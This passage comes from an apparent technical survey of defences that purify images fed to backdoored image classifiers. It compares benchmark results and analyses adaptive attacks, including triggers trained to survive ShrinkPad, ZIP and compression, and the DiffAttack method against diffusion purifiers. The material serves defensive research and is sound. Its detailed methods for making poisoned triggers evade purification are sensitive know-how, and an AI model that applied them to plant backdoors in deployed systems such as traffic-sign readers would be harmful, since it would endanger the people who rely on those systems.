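| DataElixir | 88.6 / 1.3 / 68.9 | 94.8 / 13.6 / 34.3 | 86.3 / 34.4 / 55.7 |
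| SampDetox | 78.1 / 0.9 / 74.5 | 51.9 / 5.3 / 47.0 | 85.7 / 29.4 / 59.1 |
| SemPurify | 86.3 / 1.2 / 85.0 | 90.8 / 2.4 / 85.8 | 83.7 / 3.2 / 82.6 |

BDMAE and DataElixir change only the tiles or images they flag as suspicious. Clean accuracy was high with both methods on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but any trigger they fail to detect reaches the model intact. On average, between 26% and 40% of attacks got past BDMAE.

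DataElixir's results on CIFAR-10 have a different cause, which is that it disabled the triggers but damaged the pictures it purified. Its ASR was only 1.3%, yet its PA was almost 20 points below its CA. Picture quality measurements support this. For clean pictures, the average structural similarity between input and output was 0.60 for DataElixir, compared with 0.86 for SemPurify and 0.93 for BDMAE. A method that returned most clean pictures untouched would score close to 1, so DataElixir's figure probably covers only the pictures it redrew.

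ZIP and SemPurify, which change every picture, kept average ASR below 7% on all three datasets, and PA was never more than about six points below CA. But ZIP lost between 5 and 17 points of clean accuracy, and SemPurify lost between 2 and 7. Changing every picture isn't enough by itself. ShrinkPad lost much more accuracy than ZIP on the small pictures and let more attacks through, largely because of PhysicalBA, an attack designed to withstand it. SampDetox changed the Imagenette pictures too little to disable the blended noise.

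Methods that change the whole picture reduced accuracy most on traffic signs, where ShrinkPad and SampDetox each lowered CA by more than 46 points. Many signs differ only in a digit or small symbol that takes up a few pixels of a 32×32 picture, so a small change can make one sign look like another, while a truck is still recognizable when blurred.

### How far to trust the ranking

Yu and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, under rules that suited SemPurify. They used DataElixir only at inference, gave SampDetox no diffusion model trained on the task, and left out methods that need clean images, such as REFINE. These rules are reasonable for a customer of a black-box service, but the table doesn't rank the methods under the conditions each was built for.

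ZIP is the easiest competing method to check because Shi and colleagues had already tested it against three of the same attacks on the same type of classifier. The table below compares average PA (%) across those three attacks.

| Pictures | ZIP, Shi and colleagues | ZIP, Yu and colleagues | SemPurify, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72.5 | 75.7 | 86.6 |
| GTSRB | 90.7 | 81.6 | 90.1 |
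| Imagenette | 83.0 | 82.1 | 84.3 |

The retest was fair to ZIP on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, but on traffic signs ZIP did nine points worse than in the original paper. With the original figure, it would have matched SemPurify there. On Imagenette, SemPurify's lead is only about as large as the difference that changing the blur kernel can make. Its lead on these attacks is therefore reliable only on CIFAR-10.

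### When the loss of clean accuracy is worth it

A user who purifies every picture pays for it on ordinary pictures, which are usually the great majority. If a share q of the pictures carry a trigger, the model's overall accuracy is

(1 − q) · CA + q · PA

If no traffic signs carry a trigger, overall accuracy is 98.1% without a defence and 90.8% with SemPurify. SemPurify improves overall accuracy only if more than about 8% of the signs carry a trigger. On CIFAR-10, this threshold is about 4% for SemPurify and 18% for ZIP. On traffic signs, BDMAE is more accurate than SemPurify on clean images but less accurate on triggered ones, so its overall accuracy is higher until about a quarter of the signs carry triggers.

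SemPurify raises the error rate on clean traffic signs from about 2% to 9%. Overall accuracy is the wrong goal if an attacker can choose when to attack, since one misread stop sign can matter more than many misread parking signs. But some of the errors on clean signs will be on stop signs too, so a defender who thinks attacks are rare would need a strong reason to accept the higher error rate.

### Three answers for ShrinkPad

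Estimates of how much purification lowers clean accuracy also depend on who trained the classifier. ShrinkPad shrinks an image and places it at a random position inside a black frame. Its reported effect on clean CIFAR-10 accuracy ranges from mild to severe, even though all the models tested had a BadNets backdoor.

| Test | Classifier | CA, no defence | CA, ShrinkPad | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
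| Li and colleagues | VGG-19 | 91.9 | 87.6 | 4.3 |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 2.7 |
| Shi and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 82.31 | 62.89 | 19.4 |
| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 88.41 | 57.99 | 30.4 |

The type of network can't explain the difference, because three of the four tests used a ResNet-34. None of the papers gives a reason, so the following explanation is an inference from their settings and results.

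The most likely cause is how the researchers trained the classifiers. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li and colleagues used random four-pixel padding and cropping, which often leaves a strip of padding, usually black, along one or two edges. ShrinkPad with a four-pixel shrink produces much the same result, except that the object is also an eighth smaller, so the classifiers had in effect already been trained on images like ShrinkPad's output.

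The other two groups took most of their settings from BackdoorBox, the toolbox by Li and colleagues. Their classifiers behave as if they had been trained without random cropping, which shifts the training pictures and is a standard way to gain accuracy on CIFAR-10. Before any purification, the classifiers were 6 to 12 points less accurate than the ResNet-34 in the original test.

PhysicalBA provides a more direct check because its models are trained on randomly transformed pictures. When Li and colleagues tested this kind of attack against ShrinkPad, they transformed the clean training pictures as well as the poisoned ones so that the black border would not itself become a trigger. If the later groups did the same, their PhysicalBA models should tolerate ShrinkPad well. On CIFAR-10, CA fell only from 85.30% to 82.84% in Shi and colleagues' test and from 94.59% to 91.45% in Yu and colleagues'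 test. In Yu and colleagues' test, the PhysicalBA model was also six points more accurate before purification than a model with no backdoor, which suggests that the transformations had improved its training.

The traffic-sign results are harder to explain. With ShrinkPad, the PhysicalBA model had a clean accuracy of 97.41% in the earlier test and 43.87% in the later one. Perhaps Yu and colleagues trained that model without transforming its clean images, or shrank the test images more than the training images. More shrinking could also explain part of the loss on CIFAR-10.

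The loss of accuracy from ZIP also depends on the classifier. With ZIP, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures was 82.55% for the BadNets model and 58.77% for the WaNet model, although the two models were equally accurate without a defence. Clean pictures contain no trigger, so unless ZIP's settings changed between the tests, the WaNet model was more sensitive to ZIP's changes to the pictures.

A purifier's published clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy someone else's model will lose with it. Users can roughly estimate the loss without labelled data by running a few hundred ordinary images through the model with and without purification and counting how often the predicted label changes.

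### An independent retest

In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) retested ShrinkPad and ZIP as competitors to their own method. They had no stake in which of the two did better. They trained 21 backdoored classifiers, one for each of seven attacks on three combinations of network and dataset, using the default settings of BackdoorBench, a different toolkit from BackdoorBox. The figures are PA in percent.

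| Classifier | Average of 7 attacks, ShrinkPad | ZIP | BadNets only, ShrinkPad | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 58.7 | 38.7 | 67.4 | 27.2 |
| PreActResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 57.6 | 37.4 | 64.2 | 24.8 |
| PreActResNet18, GTSRB | 40.7 | 40.6 | 27.1 | 6.3 |

ShrinkPad recovered more true labels than ZIP in 17 of the 21 cases. In Yu and colleagues' test, by contrast, ZIP had the higher average PA on every dataset. The disagreement is clearest for the patch trigger, BadNets. On CIFAR-10, the three groups that tested both methods measured fairly similar PAs for ShrinkPad (63.1%, 57.9% and 67.4%) but very different ones for ZIP (79.1%, 82.1% and 27.2%).

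The tests may disagree because of the patch. The two that favoured ZIP used a randomly coloured patch of 2×2 pixels, and blurring cancels much of a random pattern. A larger or more evenly coloured patch would survive the blur better. A poor choice of λ, which sets how closely ZIP follows the blurred picture, could also restore the trigger. The disagreement is smaller for the blended trigger on CIFAR-10, where ZIP had already done badly, with PAs of 58.0%, 58.1% and 45.0%.

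Ahlers and colleagues report neither CA nor ASR after purification, so a low PA could mean either that the trigger still worked or that the purifier ruined the image. One of the 21 backdoors, the Blind attack on traffic signs, also failed to form properly and succeeded only 53% of the time without a defence. Even so, the method restored 82% of labels in one laboratory and 27% in another, so it needs more testing before anyone relies on it.

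### Seconds per picture

Yu and colleagues timed all six methods on 50 Imagenette pictures of 256×256 pixels, using one Nvidia A100, a graphics card for data centres.

| Method | Seconds per picture | Peak graphics memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 0.005 | 101 |
| BDMAE | 0.21 | 452 |
| SemPurify | 0.51 | 5,765 |
| ZIP | 1.04 | 1,579 |
| SampDetox | 12.2 | 1,737 |
| DataElixir | 15.3 | 1,632 |

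SemPurify takes about half a second to clean one picture, ZIP about one second and DataElixir more than 14 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in half a second, so these delays matter much more in driving than in sorting a photo archive. SemPurify is faster than ZIP, probably because it denoises a compressed version of the picture instead of the full one, but it needs more than three times as much memory.

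The slowest methods could be much faster. In tests by Yang and colleagues, SampDetox did almost as well with 7 denoising steps as with 140. If the timing above used all 140 steps and time is proportional to the number of steps, SampDetox would take about 0.6 seconds with 7.

BDMAE's time is misleading for a customer of a cloud service, because many of its 47 queries per picture depend on earlier answers. The customer could send the first 26 queries together, but would then have to send ten rounds of refinement one after another, followed by the final picture. That makes at least 12 exchanges with the service, or more than a second per picture if each exchange takes a tenth of a second. A customer who pays per query would also pay 47 times as much as with ShrinkPad, ZIP or SemPurify, which each need only one query per picture.

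### Sharing the work among many pictures

A diffusion model built for 256×256 pictures does about the same amount of computation whatever the size of the original picture. Ahlers and colleagues, also using an A100, found that ZIP took 1.4 to 1.5 seconds per 32×32 picture when pictures arrived one at a time, which was no less time than large pictures took. Shi and colleagues made ZIP 33 times faster per picture on a consumer graphics card by tiling 64 small pictures into one mosaic.

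Tiling may also explain why the papers differ on which method is faster. Shi and colleagues describe ZIP as three times faster than BDMAE on CIFAR-10 pictures, which ZIP can process in batches. The table above shows BDMAE as five times faster than ZIP on pictures that each fill the whole frame. Tiling can't help much with large pictures, because the user would have to shrink them first. It also can't help much when a camera's picture must be classified before the next 63 arrive.

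### Purifying only flagged pictures

For pictures that arrive one by one, Shi and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and purifying only what it flags. The average time per picture is then

detection time + share flagged × purification time

With SCALE-UP, a detector that needs only black-box access, they report a 39-fold speed-up on a stream in which 5% of the pictures carried a trigger. That figure is suspiciously high, because a detector that flagged every triggered picture and no others would still send one picture in 20 to ZIP, limiting the speed-up to 20-fold. If skipping pictures accounts for the whole 39-fold speed-up, ZIP ran on fewer than 2.6% of them, and the detector missed about half of the triggers. Another shortcut in the set-up might also explain the figure.

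Flagging reduces the cost in clean accuracy as well. Suppose a detector catches 90% of triggered traffic signs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that SemPurify does as well on the flagged signs as on any others. From the averages above, CA would be

0.95 × 98.1 + 0.05 × 90.8 ≈ 97.7

and PA would be

0.90 × 85.8 + 0.10 × 5.9 ≈ 77.8

Purifying every image gives a CA of 90.8% and a PA of 85.8%. Compared with that, purifying only the images the detector flags raises accuracy by seven points on clean signs and lowers it by eight on triggered ones. This is a good trade for most users if the detector really catches 90% of the triggers. Flagged images are still delayed by the full purification.

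FIRE, proposed by Ahlers and colleagues, is designed for this second stage. It estimates the average shift that the trigger causes in the classifier's internal features and subtracts it, leaving the picture unchanged. This takes 12 to 26 milliseconds per picture, but the user needs access to the model's internals, a small set of clean images (100 in the main tests) and a supply of flagged pictures to learn from. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, average PA was only 21.8% for the first flagged picture and rose to 72.8% by the tenth, so the method would be of little help to a car meeting its first altered stop sign.

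False alarms did limited harm to FIRE's performance. Average PA at the tenth picture fell to 71.6% when 10% of the flagged pictures were clean, and to 68.5% when 20% were. These tests did not cover triggered pictures that the detector fails to flag.

### What a decisive benchmark would hold fixed

The disagreements over ShrinkPad and ZIP suggest that the first step is to standardize the backdoored classifiers used for testing. Every group should use the same trained models and triggers, including models trained with and without random cropping. Otherwise, differences in how the classifiers were trained will partly explain differences in the results. Testing on a model with no backdoor would show how much accuracy and time users lose to purification when they were never under attack.

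Each method should use the same settings for every attack on a dataset. Results at several purification strengths would be more informative than results at one, since two methods may appear to differ only because one ran at a gentler setting. A curve of PA against CA would show this.

The benchmark would also have to set what each defender can use, including any clean images and the training data for any diffusion model. Researchers should report CA, ASR and PA together and apply the same rule to images that already belong to the target class. They should measure time on the same hardware and at the same image size, report single images separately from batches, and count the queries to the classifier. If a method depends on a detector, its results should include the detector's time and every trigger the detector misses.

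## Can triggers be trained to survive simple transformations?

Flipping and ShrinkPad work because the network learned the trigger in only one form and one place. Li and colleagues proposed both defences in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, and also showed that an attacker can defeat them by randomly flipping, shrinking and shifting the poisoned images during training. The network then learns to respond to the trigger in all these forms. Later papers call this attack PhysicalBA.

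### Training on a range of transformations

Ordinary poisoning minimises the average error over clean and poisoned images. The stronger attack also averages over transformations:

min_w E_θ [ E_(x,y) L(C(x; w), y) ]

Here w stands for the network's parameters, C(x; w) is its prediction for image x, and L is the error against label y. The inner average covers the clean images and the poisoned ones, with only the poisoned ones transformed, using settings θ. The outer average, E_θ, covers all the settings the attacker expects, such as every size and position ShrinkPad might produce. Computing this average exactly would take too long, so the attacker draws one random setting each time a poisoned image comes up in training.

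In the workshop version, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li and colleagues note that the attack is easy to design if the attacker knows the defender's transformation. Usually the attacker doesn't know it, and can't predict where ShrinkPad will place a given picture. But the formula only requires a range that includes the defender's settings. Li and colleagues used random flips and shrinking by up to four pixels.

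Training can cover all of that range. Shrinking by zero to four pixels gives 55 combinations of size and position, or 110 with flips. About 12,500 of the 50,000 training images carried the BadNets square. If the attacker draws sizes and positions evenly, even the rarest combination appears about 50 times in each pass through the data. ShrinkPad's random placement then gives no protection, because the network has learned the trigger in every position ShrinkPad can produce.

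These are the results for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with all figures showing ASR in percent.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid square (BadNets) | Fixed | 100 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| Solid square (BadNets) | Transformed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Square at 20% opacity | Fixed | 100 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| Square at 20% opacity | Transformed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
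| Label-consistent pattern | Fixed | 98.7 | 98.8 | 24.2 | 4.8 |
| Label-consistent pattern | Transformed | 96.4 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 98.7 |

The black border that ShrinkPad adds does not explain these results, because the clean training images had it too. Maps of the most influential pixels also showed that the network still relied on the trigger after ShrinkPad moved it.

The label-consistent attack was weaker on VGG-19, with an ASR of 86.0% without a defense and 90.9% under the four-pixel ShrinkPad. Li and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of poisoned images. The attack altered only a quarter of the images in one class, or about 1,250, so the network had to learn the same number of trigger variants from fewer examples.

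### Going outside the trained range

A defender can respond by shrinking the image more than the attacker expected. The attack success rate fell sharply when ShrinkPad shrank images by more than the four pixels used in training. The trigger's position probably explains much of the drop. Shrinking by eight pixels allows 81 possible positions for the shrunken image, and only 25 of them put a corner trigger somewhere it could have been during training. The trigger is also smaller than any version used in training.

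But stronger shrinking lowers clean accuracy, while an attacker loses little by training on a wider range of shrinkages. The two square triggers still succeeded almost every time against the four-pixel ShrinkPad when training had covered larger shrinkages. Only the label-consistent attack weakened, again probably because it had too few poisoned images. An attacker who can poison many images therefore has the advantage over the defender.

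### Triggers in front of a camera

Even without a defense, photographing a trigger changes its size and position in the picture, depending on the distance and angle of the shot, much as ShrinkPad does. Li and colleagues printed CIFAR-10 images with the trigger and photographed them from near and far. They also photographed scenes unlike anything in CIFAR-10 with the trigger added. For every photograph shown, the network trained on transformed triggers predicted "deer", the target label, while the ordinary backdoored network predicted the true label.

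This demonstration uses a handful of pictures, and the paper gives no success rate. The result is also somewhat at odds with the sharp drop outside the trained range, since a photograph changes lighting and sharpness as well as size. The pictures shown may have stayed close enough to the training images for the trigger to work.

Training can also make a trigger robust to these changes by accident. The Post-it that Gu and colleagues stuck on a stop sign worked without any deliberate transformation during training, probably because the stop signs in their training photographs already varied in size and position, and the yellow square varied with them.

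### Later tests of PhysicalBA

Two later groups tested ShrinkPad against PhysicalBA with a ResNet-34. The figures are percentages.

| Pictures | Test | ASR, no defence | CA, ShrinkPad | ASR, ShrinkPad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Shi and colleagues | 98.73 | 82.84 | 90.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yu and colleagues | 100 | 91.45 | 91.14 |
| GTSRB | Shi and colleagues | 100 | 97.41 | 100 |
| GTSRB | Yu and colleagues | 100 | 43.87 | 3.04 |
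| Imagenette | Shi and colleagues | 72.94 | 90.21 | 96.81 |
| Imagenette | Yu and colleagues | 69.09 | 89.93 | 85.26 |

The groups' results are close on CIFAR-10 but opposite on traffic signs, where the gap in CA suggests that their settings differed. If Yu and colleagues shrank the signs beyond the range used in training, their 3.04% result shows that ShrinkPad can disable PhysicalBA this way, but the classifier then misreads most clean signs.

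On Imagenette, ShrinkPad made the attack more successful in both tests. In the test by Shi and colleagues, it also cut poisoned accuracy (PA) from 34.29% to 13.07%. The network had learned the trigger from transformed pictures, so it probably recognised a shrunken, shifted trigger more readily than the original. The same happened with the label-consistent attack on VGG-19, whose ASR rose from 86.0% to 97.2% under the two-pixel ShrinkPad. Applying a purifier that the attacker expected can therefore be worse than applying none.

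### Triggers that survive compression

The same principle works for compression. Xue and colleagues trained networks on triggered images and compressed copies of them, penalising any difference between the internal features of an image and its copy, so that the network learned to treat a compressed trigger like the original. With a noise trigger on CIFAR-10, ASR after JPEG compression rose from 6.6% for ordinary poisoning to 98.8%, while accuracy on clean images was about one percentage point lower than without a backdoor. On face images, ASR after JPEG compression rose from 11.5% to 81.8%. After JPEG 2000 or WebP compression, ASR was at least 97.7% on both datasets.

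Switching to a compression format that the attacker did not use protects the defender only partly. Networks trained with JPEG alone still had ASRs of 67.9% under JPEG 2000 and 72.4% under WebP on CIFAR-10, with similar figures on faces. All three formats discard mainly fine detail, so a trigger that survives one has a good chance of surviving the others. On faces, lowering JPEG quality below the level used in training weakened the noise trigger more than switching formats did.

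These attacks require control over training. In their 2026 work on lossy compression, Li and colleagues consider an attacker who only releases a dataset, which someone else then uses to train a network in the ordinary way. Many invisible triggers fail in this setting because compression damages them before training begins. The attacker can prevent this by controlling how the files are compressed, since many formats can preserve more detail in some regions of an image than in others.

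They tested two versions of this idea. The first preserves the detail that an existing trigger depends on. With a neural compression method on CIFAR-10, it raised the attack success rate (ASR) of FTrojan from 12.5% to 94.9% and that of BppAttack from 44.2% to 96.2%. The second uses the uneven loss of detail across the picture as the trigger, without adding a separate one, and its ASR was 99.9% or higher on all three datasets.

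The two versions behaved very differently when the picture was compressed again at test time, as a purifier would do. The figures are attack success rates (ASR) in percent on traffic signs.

| Trigger | JPEG quality 50 | Quality 75 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan, preserved through the first compression | 10.8 | 17.9 | 25.6 |
| Uneven detail, coarse layout | 79.6 | 95.7 | 97.1 |
| Uneven detail, fine layout | 73.3 | 88.9 | 96.6 |

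Preserving FTrojan through one round of compression did not make it robust to the next. The uneven-detail trigger mostly survived, and its ASR was 98.7% after a light blur. Blurring softens the whole picture but can leave some regions softer than others, which may be why the trigger still works. That would also explain why the coarser layout survived recompression better. The paper proposes no dedicated defence, but a simple detector trained on the coarse version separated attacked from clean pictures with 86.9% balanced accuracy (guessing would score 50%).

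### Choosing at random or combining transformations

Randomizing the settings of one type of transformation is a weak defense, because the attacker can train the trigger to work on average across those settings. Choosing at random between different types is harder to beat, since the trigger has to survive each of them. For example, if a trigger always survives a shift but never a blur, picking one of the two at random stops half of the attacks. Applying both would stop all of them, but every image would then be degraded by both transformations.

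Results on PhysicalBA support using a transformation unlike those the attack was trained to survive. In a test by Shi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, plain blur, which does not shift the image, cut PhysicalBA's ASR to 1.09%, while ShrinkPad left it at 90.50%. The blur also halved clean accuracy. DeepSweep combines dissimilar transformations and loses less clean accuracy, but Qiu and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who had trained for that combination.

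Training through a transformation cannot recover a trigger that the transformation erases completely, such as a fine pattern that averages to zero under blur, but the attacker can choose a broader pattern or a visible object instead. No combination of transformations can stop every possible trigger while leaving the classifier useful, because a purifier that preserves enough of the picture to tell a stop sign from a speed-limit sign must also preserve some differences that an attacker could use as a trigger.

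### Restoring the picture with a generative model

Generative restoration does much better than ShrinkPad against PhysicalBA. In their 2026 comparison, Yu and colleagues measured the following ASR / PA percentages.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDMAE | 16.1 / 77.9 | 0.3 / 97.0 | 20.5 / 70.7 |
| ZIP | 0.8 / 86.7 | 0.8 / 89.9 | 7.7 / 86.1 |
| DataElixir | 1.0 / 72.9 | 1.2 / 39.1 | 46.2 / 52.7 |
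| SampDetox | 1.1 / 79.9 | 1.9 / 51.7 | 31.1 / 66.2 |
| SemPurify | 0.1 / 90.8 | 0.3 / 93.0 | 7.3 / 87.1 |

ZIP and SemPurify, which blur the image before restoring it, were the only methods with an attack success rate below 10% on all three datasets. They also recovered at least 86% of the true labels.

These results show less about adaptive attacks than they seem to. PhysicalBA is adapted to flipping and ShrinkPad, so it is not an adaptive attack against ZIP. A fair test would have the attacker apply ZIP to images during training.

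### An attacker who expects ZIP

Shi and colleagues ran a version of that test with two triggers, but not with PhysicalBA. They added the trigger to 5% of the training images, purified those images with ZIP, and gave the purified images the target label. ZIP used both blurred and greyscale copies to guide the restoration. At test time, the attacker used the original trigger and the defender tried several purifiers. Each cell gives CA / ASR / PA in percent.

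| Purifier at test time | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 / 24.0 / 76.1 | 85.4 / 21.8 / 48.3 |
| ZIP, blur and greyscale (as expected) | 58.0 / 79.9 / 28.0 | 75.8 / 75.2 / 33.0 |
| ZIP, greyscale only | 63.3 / 73.5 / 32.9 | 73.8 / 40.7 / 36.2 |
| ZIP, blur only | 82.4 / 18.5 / 77.3 | 81.6 / 28.8 / 51.3 |
| Blur without restoration | 80.6 / 31.4 / 70.7 | 78.5 / 63.6 / 37.0 |
| ShrinkPad | 69.3 / 10.3 / 70.4 | 75.1 / 11.7 / 47.1 |

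Generative restoration is therefore vulnerable to an attacker who expects it. As with ShrinkPad on Imagenette, purification made the attack more successful. The BadNets trigger succeeded 24.0% of the time without a defence and 79.9% of the time with the version of ZIP that the attacker expected.

Shi and colleagues conclude that switching to blur alone or greyscale alone mitigates the attack, and advise defenders to vary their transformations. The results support this for blur but hardly for greyscale, under which 73.5% of BadNets attacks still succeeded. A greyscale copy preserves the trigger's pattern of light and dark, so switching to it changes too little. If a defender used the three versions of ZIP equally often, average ASR would be about 57% for BadNets and 48% for the blended trigger. PhysicalBA defeats ShrinkPad easily, but ShrinkPad had the lowest ASR for both triggers here because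 this attacker had not prepared for it. Defenders who vary their transformations therefore need ones that preserve different aspects of the image.

The expected version of ZIP also lowered clean accuracy on the BadNets model to 58.0%, compared with 79.0% in the ordinary test. Only the poisoned training images had gone through ZIP, so the network could have learned to associate traces of ZIP's processing with the target label. Some of the successful attacks may therefore be due more to those traces than to the trigger.

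### What would settle the matter

The adaptive tests of SampDetox and REFINE are incomplete because neither attacker trained the trigger to survive the whole purifier. Yu and colleagues did not include an attacker who trains through SemPurify in their comparison.

A decisive test would give the attacker the defender's complete purifier, including the diffusion model and the list of transformations from which the defender chooses at random. The attacker would not know which transformation the defender would pick for a given image. Both clean and poisoned training images would go through the purifier, so that its traces could not act as a trigger. The attacker could choose any trigger within a set limit on visibility.

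Researchers would then compare ASR and PA with and without purification, since a purifier the attacker expects can help the attack. They should repeat the test with a second attacker who knows only some of the transformations. If both attackers fail, choosing transformations at random itself provides protection. If only the second fails, the defence depends on keeping the list of transformations secret.

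## Which triggers survive generative purification?

ZIP, SemPurify and the noise-based purifiers all rely on the assumption that triggers look unlike natural images, so a model of natural images will not reproduce them. For ZIP, Shi and colleagues state that the face, car or building in a picture resembles the diffusion model's training data, whereas mosaic patches and coloured noise are probably absent from it.

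For this to work, blur or noise has to destroy most of the trigger, and the diffusion model has to remove the rest. Shi and colleagues support the second step with a lemma about the noise the model predicts. They assume that these predictions follow a Gaussian distribution and conclude that any change the trigger causes in them is also Gaussian, but this does not limit the size of the change. They argue separately that the change is small because the model never learned such a pattern and will hardly react to it.

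A diffusion model that doesn't react to a trigger doesn't remove it. At each step, the sampler estimates the finished picture by removing the predicted noise from the noisy picture. If the noisy picture contains a remnant of the trigger, and the model predicts the same noise as it would without the remnant, the remnant passes into the estimate at full strength. It disappears only if the model treats it as noise, which is likely for specks and jagged edges but much less likely for a soft shadow, since photographs often contain soft shadows.

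### Smooth triggers

The evidence that blurring destroys most triggers comes from *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021), which used the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG, to write pictures as sums of waves from broad to fine. In natural photographs the fine waves are very weak, because colours mostly change gradually. They were far stronger in pictures with any of eight common triggers. A pasted square has sharp edges, and blending Hello Kitty into a photograph mixes two unrelated images, so neighbouring pixels differ more than usual.

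A detector that used these waves caught 90.5% of the BadNets squares on CIFAR-10 and at least 96% of each of the other triggers, although its training data included none of these triggers. A detector that used the pixels directly caught 1.4% of the squares.

This is good evidence about the triggers that attackers used in 2021, but attackers can choose others. To make smooth triggers, Zeng and colleagues first filtered the fine waves out of existing ones, but the results had poor success rates. They then searched for patterns that were both smooth and effective, and these worked better. A trigger with an excess of fine detail may also contain coarser features. For example, blurring a white square removes its edges but leaves a grey smudge.

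Neither Shi and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues, who proposed SemPurify, tested a trigger optimised for smoothness. The closest evidence for diffusion-based purifiers is that SIG's broad stripes were the hardest of ten triggers for SampDetox.

WaNet's warp changes pixel values a lot at edges and very little in smooth areas such as clear sky. Unlike a smooth trigger, it therefore has much of its effect in fine detail, which the diffusion model redraws. In tests by Yu and colleagues, WaNet's attack success rate (ASR) after ZIP was 9.1% on CIFAR-10, 14.5% on traffic signs and 2.3% on Imagenette. After SemPurify it was at most 5.7%.

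Some purifiers depend even more on the trigger being fine-grained. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) describes a defence against adversarial examples. At every step, it copies the amplitude of the input's low-frequency components into the purified image and keeps their phase close to the original, because adversarial perturbations mostly damage high frequencies. This should help preserve the object, but it would also preserve a smooth backdoor trigger.

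An attacker can also make the trigger with a diffusion model, which contradicts the natural-image assumption more directly. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied small training sets enlarged with generated pictures. Their attack alters the compressed representation inside Stable Diffusion partway through denoising and lets the model finish the picture, so the trigger appears as detail generated by the model. In three tests, DataElixir left the ASR between 51.2% and 81.5%. DataElixir is mainly for cleaning training sets, so this is weaker evidence about purifying pictures at test time.

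### Natural content as the trigger

Yu and colleagues tested a trigger with recognisable content, a faint cartoon blended over the whole image. They used Hello Kitty for the small images and a blue elephant for Imagenette. Each cell gives ASR / poisoned accuracy (PA) in percent.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.62 / 10.31 | 98.95 / 6.68 | 84.44 / 23.08 |
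| ZIP | 1.23 / 75.82 | 11.55 / 68.27 | 15.77 / 69.07 |
| DataElixir | 0.89 / 68.14 | 6.04 / 33.91 | 1.30 / 73.74 |
| SampDetox | 1.19 / 72.79 | 10.41 / 43.90 | 1.19 / 71.65 |
| SemPurify | 2.37 / 83.16 | 5.27 / 80.96 | 6.11 / 77.65 |

On Imagenette, more attacks survived ZIP and SemPurify than survived the two noise-based methods. If ordinary mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong classes, they would give an attack success rate of only about 3% for ZIP and 2% for SemPurify, so some of the cartoon's broad shapes probably still triggered the backdoor. SemPurify nevertheless recovered the true label most often on all three datasets.

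The noise-based methods' success here is surprising because both failed almost completely against blended random noise on the same dataset. One reason may be that the elephant cartoon was a weaker trigger. Yu and colleagues mixed it in at 10%, compared with 20% for the noise, and it succeeded only 84.4% of the time without a defence. A stronger cartoon might survive purification more often.

A cartoon laid over a photograph is also a weak test of the assumption. Although an elephant is natural content, a diffusion model may smooth away a transparent one floating over a church because the combination is unnatural. The same is true of pasted objects. Zeng and colleagues found that even natural images used as triggers left excess fine detail, and the detector caught 99.6% of them on CIFAR-10.

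When a person wears real glasses as the trigger, the photo has no pasting marks, and a purifier is unlikely to remove the glasses because they are so common. Neither the ZIP nor the SemPurify experiments include a trigger of this kind. So far, TRIM has the best result against object triggers.

### Remnants that the purifier has already accepted

Shi and colleagues tested ZIP against an adaptive attacker who poisoned the training data with triggered images that ZIP had already purified. More than three quarters of these attacks got through the same version of ZIP. The attacker doesn't need to find a natural-looking trigger, because purifying the triggered images produces one.

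The natural-image assumption offers no protection here. ZIP's diffusion model has already treated any remnant of the trigger as part of the picture, so it is likely to leave a similar remnant next time. The attack then only requires the classifier to learn to recognise that remnant. This is consistent with ZIP's corollary, which allows the coarse part of a trigger to survive.

This attacker was also fairly weak. Shi and colleagues reused the trigger patterns from their ordinary tests without adjusting them to leave a stronger remnant after purification. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had to purify only 2,500 images, which would take about an hour at 1.5 seconds each.

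### What attacks on adversarial purification add

Researchers have attacked diffusion purifiers much harder with adversarial examples than with backdoors. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier labels correctly after purification.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) explains why these purifiers looked so strong. An attacker normally calculates how each pixel affects the classifier's error and changes the pixels accordingly. With a diffusion purifier, the attacker has to run this calculation backwards through every denoising step. The calculated values can shrink towards zero or become extremely large, storing all the steps takes a lot of memory, and the random noise makes each calculation different.

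The attack adds a second goal of pushing the partly denoised image away from the noisy image at the same stage. This gives the attacker a useful signal at many stages, not just at the end. The attack also recomputes the process one segment at a time, so memory use hardly grows with the number of steps.

The table gives robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, for one classifier and perturbations of up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

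| Attack | DiffPure | Purifier with discrete steps |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA (queries only) | 83.37 | 81.29 |
| Square Attack (queries only) | 82.81 | 81.68 |
| Strongest earlier attack | 70.64 | 75.00 |
| DiffAttack | 46.88 | 54.69 |

DiffPure would have seemed to stop most attacks if it had been tested only against the query-based ones. On ImageNet, with perturbations half as large, DiffAttack reduced a ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 40.93% to 28.13%.

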